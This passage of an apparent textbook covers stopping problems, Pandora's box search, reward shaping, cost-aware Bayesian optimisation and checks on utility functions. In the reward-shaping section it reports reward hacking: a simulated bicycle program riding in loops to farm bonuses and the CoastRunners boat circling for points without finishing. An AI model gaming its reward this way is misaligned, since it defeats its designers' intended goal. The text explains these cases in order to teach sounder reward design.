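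Zhao's exception covers people who want one of the best few candidates, however many candidates there are, such as an athlete who cares only about an Olympic medal. They should pass over a fixed fraction of the candidates, as in the original problem.

The number of candidates to pass over also depends on how quality is distributed. Blanc, Borthagaray and colleagues (2016), in *Secretary Problem with Quality-Based Payoff*, kept Bearden's payoff but replaced the uniform distribution with others. If quality is exponentially distributed, so that a few candidates are far better than the rest, the recruiter should pass over the first 19 of 100 candidates, or the first 1,021 of 10,000. Giving one candidate a quality of 1 and all the others 0 recovers the original problem. They also proved that, whatever the distribution, someone maximising expected quality never needs to pass over more than about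 37%. A recruiter who is unsure how much better the best candidate will be therefore knows that the 37% rule, if wrong, probably passes over too many candidates.

### Do people stop too early?

In experiments, people tend to stop sooner than the 37% rule recommends. Bearden cites a 1997 study by Seale and Rapoport and several on related problems, and asks whether the cause is the unusual payoff, which rewards only choosing the best candidate. If the participants would have been happy with any good candidate, they were right to stop early, and the researchers were judging them by a utility function the participants didn't have.

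Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006), in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, ran two experiments without that all-or-nothing payoff. Participants learned how each candidate compared with the earlier ones, and earned more for choosing a better one. They still stopped earlier than the best policy the researchers calculated for these payoffs. Zhao cites this study when defending early stoppers, on the grounds that most people aren't set on having the very best. That is a fair defence of participants in the earlier experiments, who earned nothing for the second-best candidate, but it doesn't work here because the payoffs already rewarded good candidates.

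The participants may still have cared about something the payoffs left out, such as their time. In Bearden's version with 100 candidates, someone who passes over the first 4 instead of the first 9 hires a candidate of average quality 0.88 instead of 0.905, but conducts only 17 interviews on average instead of 31. Passing over 4 is the better choice for them if avoiding an interview is worth more than about 0.002, or a five-hundredth of the difference between the worst candidate and the best, and a little boredom would be enough to make it worth that much.

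People may also stop searching too soon because they overestimate how good an early leading candidate is. Their choices alone can't show whether they misjudged the probabilities or made no error and were just saving time. An experimenter could test this by making each interview quicker. People who were saving time should then search for longer, whereas a misjudgement of quality would have the same effect as before.

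Other omitted costs make longer searches reasonable. Szajowski (2008), in *A rank-based selection with cardinal payoffs and a cost of choice*, added a cost for the stress of committing oneself, which is higher on average for earlier decisions. With 100 candidates, a recruiter who would otherwise pass over the first 9 should pass over the first 11 if this cost is 0.1 and the first 13 if it is 0.2. So we can't judge whether a search was too short or too long without specifying what the searcher wanted.

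### Paying to look

Most searches take time or money. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied this with a problem he named after Pandora. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows the probability distribution of each prize's value, but must pay a fee to open a box and see the prize. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found, so unlike the recruiter she can go back to an earlier option. Her utility is the value of that prize minus all the fees she has paid.

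Suppose the best prize so far is worth $y$, and the next box contains a prize $X$. Opening the box gains $X-y$ if the new prize is better and nothing if it isn't. The average gain, $E[\max(X-y,0)]$, is the expected improvement. It falls as $y$ rises, because a better prize is harder to beat. The reservation value of a box with fee $c$ is the value $z$ at which the expected improvement only just covers the fee:

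$$E[\max(X-z,0)]=c.$$

If Pandora already has more than $z$, this box isn't worth opening.

For a prize uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance of beating $z$ is $1-z$ and the average gain when it does is $(1-z)/2$. The expected improvement is therefore $(1-z)^2/2$, and setting this equal to $c$ gives

$$z=1-\sqrt{2c}$$

for any fee up to 1/2. With a fee of 0.02, the reservation value is 0.8. If all the boxes are alike, Pandora should keep opening them until she finds a prize above 0.8. One box in five contains such a prize, so she opens five on average and pays 0.10. Her prize averages 0.90, which leaves 0.80. Weitzman points out that with an unlimited supply of identical boxes, the value of the whole search always equals the reservation value.

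Now suppose she gets the fee wrong when working out her threshold, but still pays 0.02 a box.

| Fee she assumes | Threshold | Average boxes opened | Average prize | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 (correct) | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Making the fee four times too high costs her exactly as much as making it four times too low. In general, if the assumed fee is $m$ times the true one, the net result is

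$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{2}}\left(\sqrt m+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

as long as the threshold stays between 0 and 1. Moderate errors do little harm, since the expression is flat around $m=1$. But as $m$ approaches zero the loss has no limit.

Leaving the fee out sets $m$ to zero. The threshold becomes 1, no prize ever reaches it, and Pandora opens every box. If there are 100, her best prize averages 0.99 and the fees come to 2, for a net result of about −1.0, which is worse than opening none. Anyone who judged the search by the prize alone would think it had gone well. Even a very rough guess at the fee would have been far better than omitting it.

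### Money already spent

Pandora's past fees count towards her utility, but they should not affect whether she opens another box. She has paid them whether she stops or continues, so they lower the value of both acts by the same amount. They are like the column shifts in the bank's cost table, which changed the totals without changing any decision. Weitzman's solution therefore uses only two facts about the search so far: which boxes are still closed and the best prize found.

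The mistake is to subtract past fees from the value of stopping but not from the value of continuing. Suppose Pandora values the prize in her hand at its worth minus all the fees she has paid, and refuses to stop until this reaches 0.8. After one box she needs a prize of 0.82, after two she needs 0.84, and after ten she needs 1, which no box contains. She has a 38% chance of getting that far without stopping, and from then on each fee further raises the prize she needs. With 100 boxes, her average net result falls from 0.80 to about 0.15.

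She could have avoided this by subtracting the same fees from the value of continuing. Suppose she has opened ten boxes and her best prize is 0.85. If she stops, she ends up with 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. If she opens one more box and then stops, her best prize improves by an average of 0.15²/2, or about 0.011, but she pays another 0.02, so she ends up with about 0.641 on average. Stopping is better by about 0.009, and it would be better by the same amount if the first ten boxes had been free.

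Past spending can matter indirectly if utility is a curved function of total wealth, because someone who has become poorer may be less willing to take risks. Even then, the spending lowers her wealth whichever act she chooses, so she must include it when calculating the expected utility of each act.

### Which box to open first

When the boxes differ, Pandora also has to choose the order in which to open them. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which she has already found a prize of 10 and two boxes remain, each with a fee of 1.

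| | Prize | Average prize minus fee | Expected improvement on 10 | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Box 2 | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 13 |

The expected improvement from either box exceeds the fee, so the searcher should open at least one. If she compared the average prizes with the 10 in hand, she would stop at once. That comparison assumes she gives up the 10 by opening a box, but she keeps it if the box is empty.

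Box 1 has the higher expected improvement and would be the better choice if Pandora could open only one more box. But she can open the other box if the first is empty, and starting with box 2 gives an expected result of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. Box 2 also has the higher reservation value. Weitzman proved that the best policy is always to open the box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop when the best prize found exceeds the reservation values of all the remaining boxes. Each reservation value depends only on that box's own fee and prizes, so Pandora doesn't have to work through all the possible orders.

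For a box that contains either a prize $R$ with probability $p$ or nothing, the reservation value is $R-c/p$, provided this isn't negative. Box 2 does well because its prize, though unlikely, would end the search. More generally, the size of prizes below $z$ doesn't affect a box's reservation value, since Pandora wouldn't stop for any of them. She should therefore often open a risky box before a safe one, even if her utility is linear in the prize.

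In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega. The company does slightly better by trying omega first, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9, because omega has a one-in-five chance of a very large saving. This is true even though alpha costs less, takes less time, has a higher average saving and is less risky. The differences in these examples are small, but Scully and Terenin cite an example in which always opening the box with the highest expected improvement, net of its fee, can be worse than the best policy by any amount. Dividing expected improvement by the fee is not a reliable alternative. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* that when all the fees are equal, this ratio ranks the options in the same order whether the fee is tiny or enormous.

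Weitzman warns that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The prizes must be independent, so that opening one box gives no information about another. Pandora must open a box before taking its prize, and only the best prize counts. A company that could use both technologies at once would need a different utility function and probably a different order.

### Rewards for every step

Pandora pays for each box as she opens it. Designers of AI systems often also assign rewards or costs to each step in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The utility of a sequence of acts is then the sum of the rewards at each step, so a small reward repeated many times can outweigh everything else.

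Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates this with a robot on a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. The robot's journey ends when it enters either exit. One square in the middle row is blocked. Every move also brings a fixed reward, usually −0.04.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot always moves in the direction it chooses and starts in the bottom right corner, just below the bad exit. It can reach the bad exit in one move, but needs four to go round to the good exit.

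| Reward per move | Bad exit | Good exit | Never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −3 | falls without limit |
| −0.04 | −1.04 | 0.84 | falls without limit |
| +0.04 | −0.96 | 1.16 | rises without limit |

With a reward of −1 per move, the robot rushes to the bad exit to end its journey quickly. At −0.04, it goes round to the good one. Any value between −2/3 and 0 leads it from this starting square to the good exit, so the designer can set a penalty much larger than 0.04 without changing the outcome. But if the reward per move is positive, however small, the robot wanders forever.

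Changing the reward per move from −0.04 to +0.04 adds the same constant to every reward, but it isn't a positive affine transformation of utility because the outcomes are whole journeys. A journey of 100 moves gains 8, while a journey of four gains only 0.32. Adding a constant to each step is harmless only if every journey has the same number of steps.

In the textbook's version, the robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Consider the square just to the left of the bad exit, with the blocked square on its other side. The direct route to the good exit is up and then right, but each attempt to go up has a 10% chance of slipping into the bad exit. With a penalty of 0.04 per move, the robot takes that risk. With a penalty of 0.01, it pushes against the blocked square instead, staying in place until it slips up or down to safety. This takes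 five moves on average, and half the time the robot ends up on the lower square and has to go the long way round.

The right behaviour depends on the value of the robot's time. A penalty of 0.04 per move means that 50 moves are as bad as ending at the wrong exit instead of the right one, and a penalty of 0.01 means that 200 are. As with the car buyer's weights, this exchange rate is easier to judge than the number alone.

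### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

A program that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it by trial and error. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried this with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap.

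Suppose the goal is 200 metres away and worth 1,000 points, and the bonus is 1 point for each metre closer. Riding straight there earns 1,200 points. If there is no penalty for moving away, a loop that goes 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 points a lap, so after 121 laps the program has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal. Raising the value of the goal only increases the number of laps needed. But if the program loses 1 point for each metre it moves away, a lap earns nothing.

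Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it is, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses over a journey of $T$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_T$. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so all of them cancel except those at the two ends:

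$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever a journey can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every complete journey. The total is the same for a journey that never ends if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because the final term shrinks to zero. The bonuses therefore add the same constant to the utility of every behaviour available from the starting point. This is a positive affine transformation, so it can't change which behaviour is best.

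Small departures from the formula bring the problem back. Suppose a designer leaves out $\gamma$ and uses $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, while the program discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. The program starts in a state with potential 0 and can move back and forth to one with potential 10. The bonuses alternate between +10 and −10, but each counts less than the one before, so their total is 10 − 9 + 8.1 − …, or about 5.3. The program therefore gains by going back and forth forever, whereas with the correct formula the total is zero.

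The potentials of the final states also matter. If there is no discounting, and the grid's designer gives the bad exit a potential of 3 and the good exit a potential of 0, the bad exit is effectively worth 2 and the good exit 1. The robot therefore heads for the bad one.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, only potential-based changes are safe in every environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment has to use this form. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof assumes that the environment's possible transitions are complete in a certain sense, and Porteus had published an earlier version of the main result in 1975. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. For example, raising the penalty for a move in the grid from 0.04 to 0.05 isn't a potential-based change,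 but it doesn't alter the robot's best route from the bottom right corner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best behaviour in a given task.

Such bonuses can't change which behaviour is best, but they can speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a program with potential-based bonuses learns in the same way as one that has no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of how good each act is. The bonuses are therefore a first guess, which experience can correct. A bad guess may slow the program down, and the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same doesn't cover what the program does while it is still learning.

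The formula also doesn't correct the rewards the designer started with. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. Adding potential-based bonuses to that score would have left circling just as attractive. The designers would have had to make finishing the race the basic reward and use the targets only as a guide. For example, the potential could be the number of targets currently knocked out, and zero once the race is over. Without discounting, the boat would then gain a point for each target it hit and lose the point when the target reappeared, so a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

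## Choosing the next trial when optimising a costly function

In most experiments, unlike with Pandora's independent boxes, the result of one trial gives information about others. If a baker's bread turns out well at 220 degrees, she will expect much the same at 222. Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate, using a probability model of the function to choose each next trial. Engineers use it to design materials, control robots and choose the settings for training neural networks, where one trial can take hours.

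### From a model to the next trial

The search starts with a model of the unknown function. Most researchers use a Gaussian process, which gives the value at every setting a normal distribution and makes the values at nearby settings similar. After each trial, Bayes' rule updates the whole model.

The searcher also needs a utility function $u(D)$, which gives a number to any set of data $D$ for how good it would be to finish the search with those data. For each possible trial $x$, a program then considers the results $y$ that the model predicts and works out the average gain in utility:

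$$\alpha(x)=E\bigl[u(D\cup\{(x,y)\})\bigr]-u(D).$$

The searcher runs the trial with the highest $\alpha$, adds the result to the data and starts again. This is MEU with trials as the acts and sets of data as the outcomes.

Suppose the baker's scores are exact, and after the trials she will use the best temperature she has tried. Then $u(D)$ is the highest score so far, and $\alpha$ is the expected improvement on it. If her best score is 6, a temperature with a predicted mean of 6.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. Another with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.40. She should try the second, although its predicted score is lower, because if the result is bad she can still use the temperature that scored 6.

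This calculation treats the next trial as the last. When more trials remain, a result that brings no improvement can still be useful if it shows where to look next. A full application of MEU would add the expected gain from later trials, assuming that the searcher chooses each one optimally. But Garnett shows that the computation grows exponentially with the number of trials. If a program considers 1,000 settings at each step and 10 possible results for each setting, looking two steps ahead takes $10^8$ calculations and looking five steps ahead takes $10^{20}$.

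Most methods therefore look only one step ahead. H. J. Kushner, who proposed some of the first such methods, argued in 1964 that looking a short way ahead may even work better in practice than the full calculation. The full calculation is optimal only if the model is right, and a policy that relies less on the model may be less affected by the model's errors.

### What the data are for

The formula works with any utility function for data, so the searcher has to choose one. Garnett describes four common choices and relates them to what happens after the search.

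| Utility | What it measures | Final decision it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | Highest predicted mean among the tested settings | Adopting one of the tested settings |
| Global reward | Highest predicted mean among all settings | Adopting any setting, tested or not |
| Cumulative reward | Sum of all the readings | None, because each trial's own result is what counts |
| Information gain | Reduction in uncertainty about the best setting or its value | None, because the aim is knowledge |

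The first two also assume that utility is linear in the score.

Suppose the baker has tried 200, 210 and 220 degrees. If the scores are 3, 4 and 5, her model predicts a 7 at 240 degrees. If they are 5, 6 and 5, it predicts nothing better than 6 at any temperature. The second set has the higher simple reward (6 against 5), but the first has the higher global reward (7 against 6). The second set is more useful to her if she has to use a tested temperature tomorrow. The first is more useful if she is willing to bake at 240 degrees without testing it, provided that the model is right.

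Cumulative reward is 12 for the first set and 16 for the second. It suits a baker who sells her test loaves, or a scientist looking for as many members of a rare and valuable class as possible. Information gain can be a poor choice for either of them. If bread is almost equally good at 209 and 211 degrees, finding out which is very slightly better reduces the baker's uncertainty about the best setting but makes no difference to her customers.

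The choice of utility changes which trials the searcher runs. Garnett simulates several policies on the same function, each looking one step ahead. With simple reward, which counts only tested settings, the first ten trials all stayed near a peak that was already visible, and the search reached the highest peak on trial 19. With global reward, the search explored more evenly and reached the highest peak on trial 15. Global reward can make it worthwhile to test right next to the best known setting, because the result reveals which way the function is rising. With simple reward, the searcher has to guess that direction and test a setting there. These results come from one simulated function, so they don't establish which policy is better on average.

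A fifth utility resembles the all-or-nothing payoff in the secretary problem. It gives 1 for any improvement on the best value so far, whatever its size, so the searcher maximises the probability of improvement. In one of Garnett's examples, she therefore chooses a setting with a 99.9% chance of a small improvement over one with a 72.6% chance, although the second has a 28% higher expected improvement. On the simulated function, this policy made only tiny gains in its 20 trials and never found the highest peak. When Garnett counted only improvements of at least a tenth of the predicted range, the search found the peak on trial 15. That threshold is part of the utility function, and he concedes he set it somewhat arbitrarily.

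### Rewarding the highest reading

Real instruments are noisy. Some researchers nevertheless let $u(D)$ be the highest reading in the data, a utility that Garnett calls "tempting, but nonsensical".

Suppose the function is flat, with a true value of zero everywhere. The highest of ten readings averages 1.54 if the instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 7.7 if they have a standard deviation of 5. An engineer who maximised the highest reading would therefore choose the worse instrument, and would even pay extra for it. Taking more readings also raises the average maximum without finding a better point. With a hundred readings from the better instrument, it is 2.5.

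The optimizer's curse has the same statistical cause, but it leaves the searcher with a forecast that is too high. Here she also uses the inflated estimate to choose her trials, so she wastes them where the noise is greatest.

The next table covers ten settings whose true values differ, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The engineer takes one reading of each setting.

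| Standard deviation of the noise | Average highest reading | Average simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 7.85 | 0.30 |

Simple reward uses the model's predicted means, which shrink noisy readings towards the prior mean. If the model is right, the last column also gives the average true value of the setting she adopts. As noise increases, that value falls while the highest reading rises.

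When readings are exact, the two utilities are identical, so the highest reading is a sound choice. It is also a reasonable approximation when the noise is small compared with the real differences, as in the second row. Noise does not bias cumulative reward, because errors that average zero still average zero when summed, whereas taking the maximum tends to select readings with large positive errors.

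### Dividing by the cost

None of these utilities includes the cost of a trial. With simple reward, global reward or information gain, another trial never lowers expected utility, so the searcher has no reason to stop before her budget runs out. Garnett suggests subtracting the total cost from the utility of the data, if both are in the same units. In practice, many people divide instead. They choose the trial with the highest

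$$\frac{\text{expected improvement}}{\text{cost}}.$$

Xie and colleagues' objection about equal fees applies here too, because the ratio leads to the same choices whether every trial costs 0.0001 or 1,000,000. Yet the price should matter. If trials are almost free, she can begin with long shots and fall back on safer settings later. If they are very expensive, she may run only one, and should then choose the setting with the highest expected improvement.

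Unequal costs can cause much greater losses. Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* that the best policy can gain arbitrarily many times as much as either the ratio or plain expected improvement does.

The proof uses two types of setting, one cheap and one expensive. Suppose the budget is 110 euros, the best value so far is 0, and the values of untested settings are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The two halves of the proof use different cheap settings, labelled dull and lively in the table.

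| Setting | Cost (euros) | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Improvement per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0040 |
| Lively | 1 | 0.99 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Expensive | 110 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.0036 |

First suppose the searcher has many dull settings and one expensive one to choose from. The dull settings have the higher ratio, so she tests one. She can then no longer afford the expensive setting, so she spends the rest of her money on dull ones. The best of 110 dull settings brings an average gain of only 0.025, while the expensive one would have brought 0.40. If the dull settings cost a cent each and had a standard deviation of 0.0001, she could test 11,000 of them and would gain about a thousandth of what the expensive one offers.

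If lively settings replace the dull ones, plain expected improvement is slightly higher for the expensive setting. A searcher who ignores cost therefore spends the whole budget on that setting and gains an average of 0.40, while testing 110 lively settings would have gained 2.5.

This second loss grows very slowly when values are normally distributed. Plain expected improvement would be 100 times worse than the best policy only if the budget covered more than $10^{300}$ lively settings. Other distributions produce large losses much sooner. Suppose one setting brings a certain gain of 1 but uses as much of the budget as 110 others, each of which has a 1% chance of a gain of 99 and otherwise brings nothing. Each of the others has an expected improvement of 0.99, so the searcher chooses the first setting, although trying the 110 others would have gained 66 on average.

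Astudillo and colleagues compare the ratio with a similar rule for knapsack problems, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Packing items in order of value per kilogram works well, and if the packer takes the single most valuable item instead whenever it is worth more than the whole bag, the result is always worth at least half of the best possible. But the values of items in a bag add up, whereas only the best setting found counts in optimisation, so using the ratio amounts to maximising a sum when the intended utility is a maximum. If the gains from the 110 dull settings could be added, they would come to 0.44, more than the 0.40 from the expensive setting, and the ratio would have led to the right choice.

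They also compared the rules on eight test problems, four artificial and four based on practical tasks. Plain expected improvement did worst on some, and the ratio or a variant of it did worst on others. Their own method, which looks up to four trials ahead and takes the remaining budget into account, compared well with both. It took about 1.5 to 7 minutes to choose each trial, while the simpler rules took under half a minute. The extra time hardly matters when a trial takes hours, as in one of their problems, but it would not be worthwhile for trials that take seconds.

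### Subtracting the cost instead

Xie and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2024. It gives each untested setting $x$ a reservation value $g$, as if the setting were one of Pandora's boxes:

$$E[\max(f(x)-g,\,0)]=\lambda\,c(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the unknown value of setting $x$, $c(x)$ is the cost of testing it, and $\lambda$ converts cost into units of value. The searcher tests the setting with the highest $g$, updates the model and recalculates $g$.

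If $\lambda$ is 0.001 in the example, so that one unit of value is worth 1,000 euros, then $g$ is 0.009 for a dull setting, 2.7 for a lively one and 0.85 for the expensive one. The searcher therefore correctly prefers the lively settings to the expensive one, and the expensive one to the dull ones. If she only has a fixed budget, she has no direct way to know what $\lambda$ should be, and a bad choice can bring back the old mistake. With $\lambda=0.0038$, the expensive setting no longer seems worth its price, and she would spend the budget on dull ones.

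When $\lambda$ is small, $g$ is approximately

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sigma}{\lambda c}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the setting's predicted mean and standard deviation. This looks like the formula for a risk-seeking engineer choosing a final design, but the searcher's utility is still linear in the score. Uncertainty is valuable to her because she can discard bad results, and it is more valuable when trials are cheap.

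When the values of different settings are independent, Weitzman's theorem guarantees that this method is optimal if costs are subtracted from the final value. Xie and colleagues proved that, for the right $\lambda$, it is also optimal for a budget that only has to hold on average. Neither result covers the usual case, in which one trial gives information about other settings. The method uses that information after each trial, but doesn't consider how much a trial might reveal about other settings when choosing it. Xie and colleagues therefore expected it to do best when the important choices are between settings far apart, as is common when many parameters are adjusted at once.

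Their experiments partly support this. On random functions with 8, 16 and 32 inputs and unequal costs, the index was usually about as good as the ratio. It matched or beat the other methods on a pest-control task with 25 inputs and a simulated spacecraft landing with 12. But it did poorly on a robot-pushing task with 14 inputs, where the ratio did best. A variant that halves $\lambda$ whenever no further trial seems worth its cost was more robust, and came second on the robot-pushing task. With equal costs and 32 inputs, no method did better than choosing settings at random.

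The ratio thus often works well in practice, despite the theorem. One likely reason is that the values in the theorem's examples are independent, so cheap trials reveal nothing about expensive settings, whereas in ordinary tuning they often provide useful information about them. The ratio is also quick to compute, and it is the standard way of allowing for cost in BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation. But when Xie and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem modelled on the theorem, with one narrow region of uncertain and expensive settings, the ratio did far worse than their index. A designer who knows that the most promising settings are also the most expensive therefore has good reason to avoid the ratio.

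### When to stop

The searcher can use the same comparison of improvement with cost to decide when to stop. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, recommend stopping when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than $\lambda$ times its cost. This happens exactly when no untested setting has a $g$ above the best value found, which is also when the highest ratio of expected improvement to converted cost falls to 1. The size of a uniform cost therefore affects when the search ends, even though it doesn't affect which trial the ratio selects.

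The searcher has to express both quantities in the same units. In the paper's example, someone would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to raise a classifier's accuracy by 0.01, so $\lambda=0.01/1000=10^{-5}$. If the program measures accuracy in percentage points, the same preference gives $\lambda=10^{-3}$. With $\lambda=10^{-5}$, that program could run for up to 28 hours to achieve a gain on which the person would spend only 17 minutes.

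Xie and colleagues proved that, when the searcher chooses trials by the index or the ratio, this rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first trial. They measure performance by adding the total cost of the trials to the amount by which the best setting found falls short of the best possible one. The proof works because, until the rule ends the search, both methods always choose a trial whose expected improvement is at least its cost. The expected total improvement after the first trial is therefore at least the expected total cost of the later trials.

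The guarantee also limits how long the search is likely to last. Suppose the first setting is expected to fall 20 units short of the best, and every trial costs 1 unit. The total cost then averages at most 21 units, so the search has at least a 95% chance of ending within 21/0.05 = 420 trials.

No guarantee stronger than doing no worse than stopping at once could hold for every problem, because stopping at once is the best policy when each trial costs more than the whole range of possible values. In other problems, the rule can meet this guarantee and still miss a large gain. Suppose one of 100 settings is worth 50 and the rest nothing, each trial costs 1, and the searcher already has a setting worth zero. Another test, which also costs 1, would reveal the valuable setting but can't itself produce an improvement. Each of the 100 settings has an expected improvement of 0.5, so the rule stops.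 Running the informative test and then the right trial would have gained 48, but the rule misses this because it looks only one trial ahead.

The researchers tested the rule against six others at three values of $\lambda$, using records of 2,000 neural-network configurations on each of 35 datasets. Depending on $\lambda$, the rule ranked among the best three on 21 to 26 datasets when paired with the index, and on 24 to 28 when paired with the ratio. Ranking the seven rules at random would have put it there on 15 on average. In a separate count covering six datasets, 584 of 600 searches stopped before the limit of 200 trials. Many searches ran to the limit when the researchers paired the rule with other ways of choosing trials, so the stopping rule and the way of choosing trials have to suit each other.

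The rule did less well in other experiments. In a search over network sizes, simpler rules, including one that stops after five trials without improvement, had a lower combined shortfall and cost on two of three image datasets. In another experiment, where the program had to learn the costs as it went, the rule did worse on one dataset than stopping at the start. The guarantee doesn't exclude that, because it holds only on average over functions that fit the model, and because the program ignored the stopping rule early on, while the model was still unstable.

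Some of the poor results may have arisen because the program chose configurations by their error on one set of examples, the validation set, while the researchers judged them by their error on a separate test set. On the 21 datasets where the rule ranked in the top three with the index at the middle value of $\lambda$, the 20 best configurations by validation error included, on average, 84% of the 20 best by test error. On the other 14 datasets, they included only 36%. These figures don't prove that the mismatch caused the poor results, but a better stopping rule couldn't have removed the mismatch, because every rule in the comparison relied on the same validation errors.

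## Choosing well when the utility function is in doubt

An experiment can test a prediction, but it cannot show whether a ministry has put the right price on noise, because the ministry would need that price to judge the result. The ministry can still examine its utility function before maximising it, and it can choose in ways that lose less if the function is wrong.

### Checks before maximising

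The easiest check is to imagine two outcomes where the better one is obvious and see which has the higher utility. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this check to published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a drive that ended in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stayed parked. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to test, seven gave the crash a higher score. For example, a function that adds 1 point for each kilometre of progress and subtracts 3 for a collision would give 2 points for crashing after 5 kilometres and none for staying parked.

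A stricter check adds a third outcome, a successful trip, and works out how much risk the function would accept. Suppose a successful trip of 10 kilometres is worth 10 points, a crash halfway is worth −90 and staying parked is worth 0. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected utility when 90% of trips succeed, so the function approves of a car that crashes about once every 95 kilometres. All nine published functions would have accepted more crashes than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

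One objection is that a realistic crash penalty may teach a beginning driving program never to drive, because it crashes so often at first. The paper's answer is that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the program improves.

Another check is to vary the numbers in the utility function until the choice changes. In the earlier example, car B cost 4,000 euros more than car A and had two more safety points, so B is better if a safety point is worth more than 2,000 euros. A buyer unsure whether a point is worth 3,000 or 5,000 doesn't need to settle the question, because B is better either way. Varying one number at a time can miss combinations that change the choice. Suppose a safety point is worth 2,500 euros and B also costs 500 more in fuel, so B is ahead by 500. Lowering the value of a safety point to 2,300 leaves B ahead by 100, and so does raising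 the extra fuel cost to 900. Making both changes puts A ahead by 300.

If the choice does depend on the doubt, the buyer can calculate how much resolving it is worth. Suppose a safety point is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 4,000 euros to her. B is then either 2,000 worse than A or 4,000 better, so on average it is 1,000 better and she should buy it. Finding out first would save her the loss of 2,000 half the time, so it is worth up to 1,000 euros. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes Chajewska, Koller and Parr's method, which applies this calculation to questions. It puts a probability distribution over possible utility functions and asks the question with the highest expected value. If no remaining question would gain enough to justify the trouble of asking it, the adviser should stop asking and choose.

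### Three rules for several candidates

Suppose someone has narrowed their intended utility down to two functions and must choose between three options before finding out which is right.

| | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Average | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −5 | 29 | −20 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who maximised only one of the functions would choose A or C. B falls a little short of the best option under each function, but it has the highest average with equal weights, the smallest maximum regret and the best worst case, so all three rules choose it.

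Averaging is still MEU, but it treats which utility is right as one more uncertain state. It requires a probability for each candidate, though often a rough one is enough. In the table, B has the highest average when utility 2's probability is between about 14% and 60%.

Minimising the largest regret and maximising the worst case need no probabilities, which helps when there is no good basis for assigning them. But both rules count a far-fetched candidate as much as a likely one. If utility 2 had only a 1% chance of being right, A would average 9.7 and B about 6, yet both rules would still choose B. It is reasonable to leave such an unlikely function off the list, but someone then has to decide how unlikely is too unlikely, which is a judgement about probability.

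### Putting the candidates on one scale

Dividing every value of utility 2 by ten is a positive affine transformation, so utility 2 still represents the same preferences.

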